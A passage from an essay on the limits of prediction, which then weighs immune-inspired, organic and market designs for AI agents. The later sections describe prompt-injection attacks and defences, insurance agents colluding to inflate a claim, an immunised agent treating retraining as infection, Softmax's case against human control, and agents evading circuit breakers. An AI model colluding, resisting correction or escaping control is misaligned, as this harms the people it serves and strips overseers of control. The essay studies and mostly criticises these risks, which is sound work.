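A model could predict levels well just by assuming that everyone would keep the same rank, because people who had many monocytes before the vaccination tended to have many the next day. Predicting the change is closer to predicting the response itself, and the models mostly failed at this for monocytes and *CCL3*. The two successes with monocytes may have been luck, because about 25 models attempted that task and one in twenty would pass the usual test by chance.

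Antibodies were the exception, but predicting them did not require a sophisticated model. A baseline the organisers had included, which ranked people only by their starting level, tied for the best prediction of the change in antibodies. Its correlation was 0.89 (ignoring the sign), because people who started with few antibodies gained the most. This is partly arithmetic, since someone who goes from 10 units to 100 has a tenfold rise, while someone who goes from 50 to 100 has only a twofold rise. Across all six tasks, only the winning team earned more points than this baseline. A second baseline ranked people by age, which had done very well in the first contest, but it did not significantly predict any of the outcomes.

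However, the second contest had only 21 people to predict, so it could easily miss a modest effect. With that few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant. The third contest, which was open to the public until November 2024, had 117 people for training and 54 for testing, which lowers the threshold to about 0.27. A model with a true correlation of 0.3 would usually have fallen below the threshold in the second contest but would have a better than even chance of exceeding it in the third.

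More recently, researchers have also used the project's data to try to predict how long the response lasts. Sitani, in *Multi-Task Multimodal Fusion with Tabular Foundation Models for Pertussis Booster Response Prediction*, combined four kinds of blood measurement in one model. Given one person with a strong response and one with a weak response, the model would correctly identify the strong responder about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure for how well antibodies lasted between day 30 and day 120 was about 76 per cent. This second result is more interesting because starting levels already predict the early rise so well, but its margin of error runs from 52 to 95 per cent, so the true figure could be barely better than guessing. Hao, de Silva and Tomic (2025), in *Integrative mapping of preexisting influenza immune landscapes predicts vaccine response*,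 also predict influenza vaccine responses from the immunity people already have.

Even the responses of single cells are hard to predict. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held a contest to predict how human stem cells would respond when researchers altered one gene at a time. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) reports that teams could learn from 150 alterations and check their progress on another 50, while the organisers kept 100 for the final test. More than 1,200 teams took part. A later model, *Lingshu-Cell* (2026), had the best average rank when its developers compared it with leading methods from the contest, but its predicted changes in gene activity had a correlation of only 0.31 with the real ones. These cells grow in a dish under controlled conditions, so a person's immune system, with billions of cells and a lifetime of past infections, is likely to be even harder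 to predict.

### Grades, evictions and lost jobs

Social scientists usually have more people to study than immunologists do. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of American children born around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. By the time the children were nine, the study had collected 12,942 pieces of information about each family, from household income to teachers' reports. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used these data for a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and persistence, whether the family had suffered material hardship or been evicted, and whether a parent or other carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

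The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the 4,242 families and kept the rest for scoring. They measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

with the errors added up over all the hidden families. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average score 0. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11 per cent.

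The organisers' own simple model did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. Its four inputs were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. Although the teams used widely varying methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the true outcomes. This makes it unlikely that a better method would have done much better with the same data.

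Low scores for rare events should be interpreted with care. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6 per cent of families in the training data had been evicted, compared with 21 per cent in which a carer had lost a job, and that R² is hard to compare between outcomes that differ so much in frequency. A model that predicts that nobody will be evicted is right 94 per cent of the time, but it cannot help a housing charity identify families at risk.

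Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. The researchers divide the error into two parts. Suppose three children have identical records up to age nine, and later have grade averages of 2, 3 and 4. The best possible prediction for all three is 3, which leaves an average squared error of 0.67. This is called irreducible error, because no method can remove it without more information about the children. If a model predicts 2.5 instead, the average squared error rises to 0.92. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which a better method or more examples could remove.

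The interviews suggested some sources of the irreducible error. Charles had a grade average of 1.75, although the best model predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and in the term being predicted he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. Lola did much better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when her mother could not. A survey at age nine could have asked about the neighbour, but it could not have recorded Charles's later move to the basement.

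These stories are plausible, but they rely on the hindsight that the contest was meant to exclude. Many other children play video games in basements and get good grades. The stories also show why collecting more data might not help. Additional questions about neighbours would reduce irreducible error, but a model would then have to estimate more quantities from the same number of children. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts, a model that allowed facts to matter individually and in pairs would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children with known grades.

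Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that a particular dataset cannot show that any prediction error is irreducible. An outcome that looks random today may be predictable once someone measures the right thing, so nobody can know that they have reached the limit. They say that newer research using government records and essays written by children is beginning to allow high accuracy. Their logical point is right, but it is no reason to expect much improvement in any particular case. They accept that some outcomes may be random and that the difficulty depends on the question. For example, it is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when.

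### Forecasting a hundred investments

Data are much more plentiful in financial markets. In *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) describe a contest that used real prices as they happened, so not even the organisers knew the outcomes in advance. Every four weeks for nearly a year, starting in March 2022, teams forecast the returns of 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like shares). For each one, a team gave the probability that its return would be in the top fifth of the hundred, the second fifth, and so on. Teams also chose a portfolio. They could use any information they liked, and the organisers offered $300,000 in prizes.

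Of the 163 teams, 38 forecast better than a simple benchmark, 47 built a better portfolio than the benchmark portfolio, and 11 did both. We would expect about 11 teams to do both if success at forecasting and success at investing were unrelated. Makridakis and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two rankings, and the teams that forecast best tended to build rather inefficient portfolios.

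*Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024) offers an explanation. A volatile share is more likely than a steady fund to finish in the top or bottom fifth. A team that knows this can beat the benchmark's forecasts without knowing which of the two the share will finish in, and so without knowing whether to buy it.

### How far a post will spread

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether online cascades, in which people share a post with others who share it again, can be predicted. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), the computer scientist Justin Cheng and his colleagues studied photos reshared on Facebook. Once a photo had a certain number of reshares, they predicted whether it would reach twice that number. About half did, so guessing would be right half the time. After five reshares, their model was right about 80 per cent of the time,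 and the speed of the early reshares was among the most useful clues.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call this approach peeking. They compare it to predicting a film's total earnings after its opening weekend, which can help a cinema but comes too late for a studio deciding what to film. They instead tried to predict the size of Twitter cascades before the cascades began. Their best model accounted for less than half of the variation in size, even with unusually good information, including how the same content had done before. The two results are compatible because much of the uncertainty about a cascade disappears in its first few steps. In Music Lab, too, early downloads helped determine which songs became hits.

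Martin and colleagues then simulated cascades on an artificial network similar to Twitter to find out how well a forecaster with perfect knowledge could predict them. Much better predictions were possible in some conditions, but accuracy fell sharply if the forecaster's estimates of a post's quality were even slightly wrong. The researchers concluded that the practical limit is probably close to what they had achieved with real data. The simulation supports this only in part, because its posts spread partly by chance, which guarantees some limit. If real people repost for discoverable reasons, the limit for real cascades may be higher, though no one is likely to discover millions of people's reasons in time to make a forecast.

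### Why weather forecasts keep improving

Weather forecasters have done far better. Their forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about a day of useful range per decade, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), by the meteorologists Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet. AI has continued the trend. Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, the news agency AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The atmosphere is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow quickly, but better measurements and models keep extending the range of forecasts.

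Adaptation matters in the CMI-PB and Fragile Families contests mainly because it makes people different from one another. Each CMI-PB volunteer's immune system has adapted to a different history of infections, and a model cannot use that history unless someone has measured its effects. People, unlike storms, can also react to forecasts, but such reactions did not affect these contests. The volunteers' immune cells did not respond to the predictions, and the Fragile Families teams made theirs after the children had turned 15.

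Poor data are a better explanation for the vaccine results. Weather forecasters know the physical laws of air and water, receive millions of measurements a day, and find out within days whether they were right. The teams in the second CMI-PB contest had no comparable laws and had to learn from 96 people. The organisers could test this explanation by training the same models on 50, 100 and 200 people. If accuracy keeps rising, the models need data from more people. If it levels off, they probably need different measurements, although a true limit on predictability would also make accuracy level off.

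The length of the forecast also matters for life outcomes. The teams used information from the first nine years of a child's life to predict outcomes six years later. Meteorologists don't try to forecast the weather on a particular afternoon that far ahead. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than at one three elections away.

Adaptation to forecasts does the most damage in markets. Traders, like meteorologists, have abundant data and quick feedback. But a trader who finds a reliable pattern moves the price by buying before the expected rise, and imitators soon remove the rest of the profit. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett ran, which beat the American stock market by a wide margin between 1965 and 2002, but not between 2003 and 2022. They think imitation was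 a major reason, though the company had also grown very large and economic conditions had changed. Better data would help a trader who got them first, but if everyone had them, prices would soon reflect them and the advantage would vanish.

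## Proposals to design AI like an immune system or an organism

The immune system usually copes with infections that nobody can predict, which appeals to engineers who have to defend computers against attacks they can't foresee. Some AI researchers now want to copy it to protect AI agents from attackers. Others take the whole organism as their model and hope that AI agents can learn to work for a larger whole, as cells do.

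### Negative selection in a computer

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a program that detects tampering with a file by copying the way the thymus removes dangerous T cells. Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System* calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The program cuts the file into short strings, which represent the body's own peptides, and generates random strings of the same length as candidate detectors. It discards every candidate that matches a string in the file, meaning that the two agree at a set number of adjacent positions, and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches a string in the file, the file has changed.

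In one of their examples, the file consists of the strings 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and two strings match if they agree in at least two adjacent positions. The program discards the candidate 1000 because its last three digits agree with those of 0000. It keeps 1101 as a detector because it doesn't match any of the four strings. If a virus then changes 0000 to 0100, the detector matches the new string at the second and third positions, which reveals the change. But if the virus changes 0000 to 1000, this detector misses it, so the program needs a varied set of detectors.

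The number of random candidates needed is approximately

−ln(P_f) / [P_m (1 − P_m)^N]

N is the number of normal patterns (the strings in the file), P_m is the probability that two random strings match, and P_f is the acceptable probability of missing a random change. The formula combines two steps. A set of D detectors misses a change with probability (1 − P_m)^D, which is close to e^(−P_m D), so reducing that probability to P_f takes about −ln(P_f)/P_m detectors. A random candidate matches none of the N normal patterns with probability (1 − P_m)^N, so the program has to generate about 1/(1 − P_m)^N candidates for each detector it keeps.

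If P_m is 0.02 and P_f is 0.1, the program needs about 115 detectors. With 50 normal patterns, 36 per cent of candidates survive, so the program has to generate about 316. With 1,000 normal patterns, only about one candidate in 600 million survives, and it has to generate nearly 70 billion. A stricter definition of a match means fewer candidates are discarded. If P_m is 0.001, the program needs only about 6,300 candidates for the same 1,000 patterns, but it has to keep about 2,300 detectors and compare them all with the file.

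Forrest and colleagues had to test almost 35,000 candidates on average to produce 46 detectors for a file of 128 random strings. These detectors caught 84 per cent of single random changes to the file. Real viruses were easier to catch because they altered many strings, and ten detectors caught a simple virus called Timid in all 100 trials. Each computer could also have its own random detectors. If each computer has a one in ten chance of missing a certain virus, and the misses are independent, the chance that five computers all miss it is one in 100,000.

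They said the method's main limitation was the computation needed to generate detectors. Forrest and two other colleagues published faster ways to generate them in 1996, and in 2011 the computer scientists Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor showed that a program could get the same results without generating them one by one. Even so, for a file that should never change, an ordinary checksum (a short number calculated from the whole file) reveals almost any alteration with far less computation. Thomas Stibor and his colleagues argued in 2005 that standard statistical methods detect anomalies better in data that do change.

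The idea of defending computers like bodies lasted longer than the algorithm. In 1996 Forrest, Somayaji and others recorded the short sequences of requests that a program normally makes to the operating system, and treated unfamiliar sequences as signs of an attack. This method keeps a list of normal sequences and doesn't use random detectors. Like the original method, it relies on the system being healthy during the recording. If an attacker has already got in, the method records the attack as normal behaviour.

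### Learning from attacks on AI agents

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. In *AgentAntibody*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built and tested an immune-style defence. They were especially interested in attacks that fit the user's request. For example, a user may tell an agent to deal with requests for a report, and a stranger may then ask for a copy. Sending it would follow the instruction, but the user may expect the agent to check before sending internal documents outside the company.

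Each "antibody" in the system is a written record of a type of attack. It describes what the attacker wants the agent to do, how the attacker tries to persuade it, and how this relates to the user's task. It also lists conditions that suggest an attack and exceptions that rule one out. When the agent reads a passage that could influence its behaviour, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how well each of the three descriptions fits it. The system multiplies the average score by the share of the conditions that hold. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and three of four conditions met, the result is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the result reaches the antibody's threshold and no exception applies, the system can delete the passage, restrict a particular action, change the agent's plan, or ask the user.

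The system learns mainly from the user's reports. A missed attack leads to a new antibody, and a false alarm makes an existing one narrower or less sensitive. Weng and colleagues tested it with four language models on three sets of tasks. These are the results for one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, when the system started without any antibodies:

| Set of tasks | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended | Tasks completed when not attacked, undefended | Tasks completed when not attacked, defended |
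| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 46.6% | 3.8% | 70.0% | 63.3% |
| AgentDyn | 58.8% | 11.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | 99.4% | 2.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

A rival defence, MELON, stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 11.6 per cent of its tasks while under attack, compared with 42.8 per cent with antibodies. The antibodies cost $6.50 in tests where running the agents cost about $245.

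Averaged over the three sets, 35 per cent of the first five attacks succeeded, but only 6.1 per cent of the first 80. By then the system had stored an average of between two and three antibodies, which were enough because each one covered many similar attacks. When Weng and colleagues made it store the exact wording of past attacks instead, every attack on LatentBoundaryBench succeeded. Protection in the model of the thymus also depended on receptors that each bind many peptides.

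The LatentBoundaryBench result is less impressive than it looks, because Weng and colleagues designed the benchmark themselves and its attacks break only four kinds of rule. A few antibodies can cover those, whereas a real user may have hundreds of unstated expectations. The system also depends on someone noticing mistakes and flagging them, which a user can't do if, for example, they never find out that a report went to a stranger.

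### Values from training, defence at run time

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), published two months earlier, in June, proposes a broader design. It compares the values an AI model acquires in training to a constitution, and the immune system that protects the model at run time to law enforcement. An agent needs both because an attacker can plant false information in its memory, and even an agent with good values may then do harm while trying to do what its user wants.

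Their design has six layers. The lowest verifies an agent's identity with hardware, and the next isolates it from dangerous inputs. Above these are fixed rules, defences that the agent learns after an attack, checks on messages between agents, and a network for sharing defences. The shared defences, which they call vaccines, can be written rules or small changes to a model's internal calculations. Before the agent uses a new vaccine, a "thymus simulator" tries it on harmless actions and measures

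autoimmunity rate = harmless actions blocked / harmless actions tested

Shen and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 to 5 per cent on the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked. That may be too high for a busy agent. If one action in 10,000 is part of an attack, a vaccine that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one. The limit also applies to combinations of vaccines, which is sensible because ten vaccines that each block a different 1 per cent of harmless actions would together block 10 per cent.

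The paper presents a blueprint, without large-scale experiments to test it. It adapts a standard model of epidemics to attacks that spread from agent to agent. In the standard model, if each infected agent would infect three others when none are protected, protecting more than two-thirds of the agents stops the outbreak. The paper's version needs correcting because vaccinated agents whose protection wears off disappear from the equations instead of becoming vulnerable again. Anyone who used it to decide how often to renew vaccines would get the wrong answer.

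Sharing the same vaccine with every agent may also cause them all to miss the same attacks. In July 2026 Reis and La Cava proposed their own design principles for AI based on immunology, including diverse and independent checks. If three checks each miss a tenth of attacks and their mistakes are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same AI model, they may miss the same attacks and do little better than one check. Designers therefore need to measure how often checks fail together as well as how often each one fails.

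### AI systems that police one another

*AI Immune System (AIS)*, from the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter of Japan's AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), proposes an immune system for whole societies of AI agents. Sensors would watch agents' activity and their use of computing resources, and local guardians could isolate a suspicious agent immediately. Regional hubs would vote on harder cases within one to three seconds, and a global layer would update the rules. The whole response is meant to take only 15 to 30 seconds, because an attack could spread to hundreds of systems before a person noticed it. Humans would make the decisions at first, but by 2035 the system would run almost entirely on its own.

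The hubs' vote is supposed to work even if attackers control some of the computers. Voting systems of this type can usually tolerate faults in just under a third of the voters, so 100 hubs could cope with 33 bad ones. But if all the hubs ran the same AI model, an attacker who found a way to fool one could probably fool the rest.

ALIGN's most controversial proposal is that standards for AI should emerge from interactions among many kinds of intelligence, rather than be imposed by humans. It says that human-imposed standards are failing because AI systems learn to get round tests and because they work in areas that people can't judge. It argues that emergent standards would be more stable, since AI systems have an interest in preserving the society they depend on, whatever their other goals.

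A price-fixing cartel also has stable norms that serve its members' interests, while its customers pay higher prices. ALIGN's first test, the Detection Challenge, includes a similar case. Participants read conversations between AI agents that assess insurance claims and try to identify the ones colluding. In one example, an agent suggests inflating a claim by 20 per cent and splitting the difference. Both agents gain from this, so they have no selfish reason to condemn it. The insurer and its customers do, but their interests count only if someone includes them. In the challenge, humans define what counts as misconduct.

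ALIGN recognises this difficulty and plans separate work to make it more likely that people will find the emerging norms acceptable, but it does not yet explain how that would work. The proposal contains no test results, and the challenge covers only the first layer, the sensors. A high score in the challenge would therefore not show whether acceptable norms can emerge among AI systems, which is the part of the plan that most needs evidence.

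### Organic alignment

Softmax, a research company led by Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, bases its proposal on cells instead of the immune system. Liver cells and muscle cells have different jobs, but *Align to flourish*, Softmax's April 2025 mission statement, says they share a goal, the flourishing of the organism. Softmax calls it "organic alignment" when members of a group who depend on one another come to share such a goal. It hopes that AI agents will learn to do this in small groups, that these groups will act as larger agents and form bigger groups, and that the bigger groups will eventually include humans.

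The mission statement contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. This approach fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and the more intelligent the AI becomes, the more often it will know better than the people giving it orders. Softmax concludes that control works best on weak AI, where people need it least. Obeying mistaken orders is a real risk, but an AI that knows better than its controllers will not necessarily act better. It could use its knowledge to benefit itself, and without any control, people could not stop it.

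Softmax's first practical step was to build games. *The Alignment League Benchmark* measures how good a teammate an AI agent is by putting it in many randomly chosen teams and checking whether those teams do better than others. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents on an asteroid gather resources, manage their energy and defend their colony against a swarm of tiny machines. They can communicate only by moving or displaying simple symbols such as a heart, and the whole team gets one score. Using random teams is a good design choice, because an agent can't succeed just by learning one partner's habits.

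The benchmark does not measure whether an agent's goals are good for anyone outside the team. An agent can be an excellent teammate while helping its team harm others, as a skilled getaway driver helps bank robbers. Softmax plans to add games with human players and games in which agents have to develop shared goals and values, which would bring the benchmark closer to Softmax's aim. But humans would still need to be on the team, or at least have their interests counted in the team's score.

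By November 2026, Softmax was running online leagues in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate. Not all the games reward the group. In one, described in Softmax's *Division standings*, agents negotiate, give one another Hearts (the game's currency), and elect a consul to tax everyone, but the agent with the most Hearts wins. Such a game can teach an agent when cooperating helps it win, which is different from teaching it to care about the others.

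In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for Softmax, Agarwal (2026) looked at how language models answer a popular poll in which everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Different models gave different answers. Agarwal also compared versions of the same model that reasoned for longer or shorter times, but drew no firm conclusion. A model risks nothing by choosing blue in a poll, so its answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it had something to lose by cooperating.

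### Immunity without human values

An immune system protects an organism regardless of how the organism behaves. It can also attack something the organism needs, such as a transplanted kidney that would save a patient's life. An AI agent with harmful goals could therefore be worse with a good immune system than without one, because it might treat its developers' attempts to retrain it as an infection.

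Shen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that an immunised but poorly aligned agent may put its own survival above human welfare, and that immunity complements alignment but does not replace it. This answer is reasonable for an ordinary security system. A designer could also let the immune system accept any update that carries the developers' digital signature. But then the agent's values would depend on whoever controls the signature, and the immune system would be no evidence that those values were good.

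*AgentAntibody* offers a better answer because its antibodies come partly from users' judgements about what an agent should not have done, so it learns something about what one person values. It does not help if that person wants the agent to harm someone else. Because it learns about individual mistakes, it also can't show what an agent would do in a situation very different from any the user has judged.

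Softmax's critics object that organic alignment cannot produce an AI that follows a given specification. Defenders of the approach agree, but regard this as an advantage. They argue that any written account of goodness is a simplified model and will fail in circumstances its writers did not imagine. They think only an AI that sees itself as part of human civilisation, and wants that civilisation to flourish, can be safe. This would be a strong argument if someone could build such an AI and check that its concern was genuine. However, the comparison with cells does not explain why AI agents would include humans in the whole they care about.

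Cells in a body cooperate largely because they share a fate. They descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, and a liver cell's genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, share our cells' fate even though they descend from bacteria, because they reproduce only inside those cells and so generally do well when the cells do. Softmax creates a shared fate inside a game by giving everyone on a team the same score. Outside the game, AI agents would share humans' fate only as long as they depended on humans, and that dependence is likely to shrink as they become more capable. Critics have therefore warned that a group of well-aligned AI agents might come to see humans as parasites.

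The comparison would be worrying for humans even if AI agents did include them in the organism. Tens of billions of cells in an adult's body die every day on a signal from the body, to make room for others or because they are damaged. This is good for the organism and no loss to the cells, which, unlike people, have no interests of their own. A collective that treated people the way a healthy body treats its cells would be a tyranny. The mission statement also uses families, teams and nations as examples of organic alignment, and these are better models for people. But one critic pointed out that nations have produced Stalin and Mao.

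### Attackers, false alarms and cancer

An attacker can study a defence before choosing how to attack it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested twelve published defences for language models against attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally stopped nearly every attack, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The twelve included MELON, the rival defence that did well against ordinary attacks on AgentDyn. The main tests of *AgentAntibody* used attacks drawn at random from existing sets, so they show that the system learns from repeated attacks but don't measure how it would do against someone trying to find its gaps.

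Defenders of these proposals can reply that immune systems face the same problem and usually overcome it. Bacteria can divide in half an hour, while humans take decades to produce a new generation, but B cells make up much of the difference by mutating and competing within days. An AI defence that learns during use has the same advantage over one that developers update twice a year. But HIV changes so quickly that it escapes one immune response after another. Shen and colleagues also warn that vaccinating AI agents heavily could speed up the evolution of attacks.

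A more sensitive defence causes more false alarms, the equivalent of autoimmune disease. On AgentDojo, one detector let through none of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini but cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70 to 37 per cent. Attackers could exploit this sensitivity by triggering a defence to block useful work, or by corrupting the vaccines that agents share. ALIGN's plan adds another risk because its monitors would act on one another's reports. If one false alarm makes other monitors more likely to raise their own, the response could escalate, as the cytokine storm did in the TGN1412 trial. The hubs' vote might stop this, but only if each hub checked the evidence independently.

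Weng and colleagues show that more precise responses can reduce the damage. When they made their system abandon the whole task whenever it detected an attack, its completion rate on AgentDojo tasks under attack fell from 57.5 to 13.8 per cent. Blocking only the suspicious action was almost as safe and much more useful. The same approach would help ALIGN's guardians, which could stop a suspicious payment without shutting down the agent that tried to make it.

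Cancer is a failure of cooperation between cells. A mutation lets a cell divide when it should not, and its descendants compete with healthy cells for space and food. In an exchange on Twitter, Shear compared the failures of organic alignment to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. He wrote that every agent has to keep itself aligned all the time and that any step could be a mistake. He added that a large organic system needs both well-meaning members and an immune system, and that an AI trying to grow without limit has already turned cancerous.

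This reply makes organic alignment depend on the kind of defence that attackers may be able to outpace. Cancers are also hard for an immune system to recognise because they grow from the body's own cells. Many tumours also attract regulatory T cells that protect them. An AI agent that began to serve itself might similarly keep the permissions and reputation it had earned by cooperating.

On the other hand, the body keeps tens of trillions of cells cooperating for decades, and most people never develop cancer. About one person in five does, but the species can survive that because other people live and have children. A cancer almost never spreads to another person, whereas an AI agent could copy itself to other computers. Softmax could begin to test Shear's answer by planting a selfish agent in a cooperative team, letting it adapt to the team's defences, and measuring how often the others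 contain it before it takes over.

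## Proposals to design AI like a market or a society

The cells of a body cooperate largely because they share a fate, but people who trade with each other usually don't share one. A baker and a flour merchant can trade without meeting or caring what happens to each other. Some researchers therefore think a market is a better model than an organism for AI agents with different owners and aims.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

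In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) gave the classic explanation of how a market coordinates strangers. He pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. A central planner cannot collect all this, because it changes daily and official statistics lump together goods that differ in quality and location. The people on the spot have to make the decisions, but they know little about the rest of the economy.

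Prices give people much of the information they lack, which Hayek illustrated with tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price of tin rises from $30 to $40 a kilogram. A food company will switch to glass jars if doing so costs $35 for every kilogram of tin saved. An electronics firm that would lose hundreds of dollars for every kilogram it went without will keep buying. Neither firm has to know about the mine, and both would act the same if the price had risen because someone found a new use for tin.

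Hayek thought that prices moved people in the right direction, though not perfectly. He accepted that a single mind with all the information could conceivably derive the same solution, but argued that nobody can gather all that information in one place.

Gode and Sunder's random traders support part of this argument, since they obtained nearly all the possible gains from trade using only their own costs or values. The laboratory bubbles show a limit to how informative prices are. The price of tin, for example, is informative when most buyers want to use the tin, but less so when they plan to resell it at a higher price.

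### Software that pays rent

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) applied Hayek's argument to software. They thought computers were becoming too complex for an operating system with fixed rules to allocate memory and processor time well, because knowledge of what each program needed was scattered among thousands of programmers. They proposed "agoric" systems, named after the agora, the meeting and market place of a Greek city.

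In an agoric system, every program, or part of a program, pays the machine's owner for the processor time and storage it uses. It charges the programs it serves, perhaps adding a royalty for its author, and the final user pays the total. Miller and Drexler compared fast memory to an expensive business district and disk storage to a cheap suburb. If fast memory costs a program 5 cents an hour more than disk, the program should stay there if its customers will pay 8 cents more for quicker replies, but move to disk if they will pay only 3 cents more. Because programs respond to these prices, no central scheduler has to know how much anyone values speed.

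Customers also need to know which programs do good work. Blacklists fail when a cheat can easily return under a new name, so Miller and Drexler expected customers to look for programs with good records instead. A newcomer could post a cash bond, which it would lose if its work was poor. Reputation services would test programs by buying from them anonymously, as restaurant critics do.

Miller and Drexler also considered why nobody had built such a system. When transactions are small, the overhead of accounting and negotiation outweighs the benefits, which is also why human economies contain firms whose employees don't charge one another for each task. They expected software markets to contain similar centrally directed groups.

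They saw an advantage over human markets, because a computer can prevent one program from reading or altering another's contents, whereas a law can only punish theft. They concluded that computation need not produce pollution or affect anyone who has not consented. This was reasonable for the programs of 1988, but an attacker can now use prompt injection to change what an AI agent does without breaking into it. AI agents also send emails, spend money and use electricity, all of which affect people who never agreed to trade with them.

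### An economy for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe markets in which AI agents trade on behalf of their users. They call such a market a sandbox economy, and its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect that, without deliberate planning, AI agents will join the existing economy, so that a crash among the agents could spread to everyone else. They cite the flash crash of 2010 as a warning.

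One way to reduce permeability is to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for money. Suppose two people want to rent the same holiday flat on the same dates. Their agents negotiate, and the agent whose user cares less about the flat gives it up in return for some of this currency, which it can spend later on something its user wants more.

Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to make such bargaining fair. Dworkin imagined people dividing resources through an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount to spend. The result is fair if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

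Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid what each item is worth to them:

| | Hour of fast computing | Access to a database | Credits left after the auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | bids 70 and wins | bids 20 | 30 |
| Ben | bids 30 | bids 60 and wins | 40 |

Ana values her computing time and leftover credits at 70 + 30 = 100, and Ben's database access and leftover credits at 20 + 40 = 60. Ben values his own share at 100 and Ana's at 60, so neither envies the other.

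But equal budgets do not make the agents equally skilled. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which more capable AI negotiators got better deals for their users, and they acknowledge that such agents might also bid more cleverly. People without agents would need some other way to have their wishes counted. Someone could also collect extra budgets by inventing identities, so the market might require proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or vouching by people who have already been verified.

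If people can freely buy credits with money, the rich will soon have more of them and the budgets will no longer be equal. The auction's fairness therefore depends on keeping credits separate from money, yet Tomašev and colleagues say a completely sealed market would be useless. They propose regulating the exchange, but any rule loose enough to make the credits valuable will give people a reason to look for ways around it.

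Agents would build reputations through signed digital certificates. A marketplace might certify that an agent had completed a hundred sales, and a later buyer could verify the signature. The certificate is only as reliable as the marketplace that issued it, and a marketplace that earns a fee on every sale has a reason to certify agents too generously.

### Market rules as a safety measure

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written by much the same team, proposes market rules as protection against a more powerful form of AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills, whereas most plans for controlling it assume a single system. For example, one agent might find company filings, a second extract the figures, a third analyse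 them, and a fourth combine the results into a financial report that none could have produced alone.

They argued partly that individual models had serious gaps. When they wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models now often complete tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which makes it more likely that a single system will become general first. Their economic argument has held up better. A business has no reason to pay for the most capable model if a cheaper specialist is good enough, so large groups of different agents may be common either way.

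They propose a long list of rules for the markets where such agents would meet, including these:

| Rule | How it would work | A difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited contact | Agents get outside data through approved channels, and people approve actions that affect the outside world | Every channel that makes the market useful is also a possible way out |
| Circuit breakers | The market slows or stops when trading speeds up suddenly or one group seizes too many resources | Agents may learn to stay just below the threshold |
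| Deposits | An agent puts up money before a risky task and forfeits it for malice or negligence | An AI judge may decide the case, and other agents may manipulate it |
| Taxes on harm | An agent pays for costs that it imposes on others | Someone has to estimate the harm |

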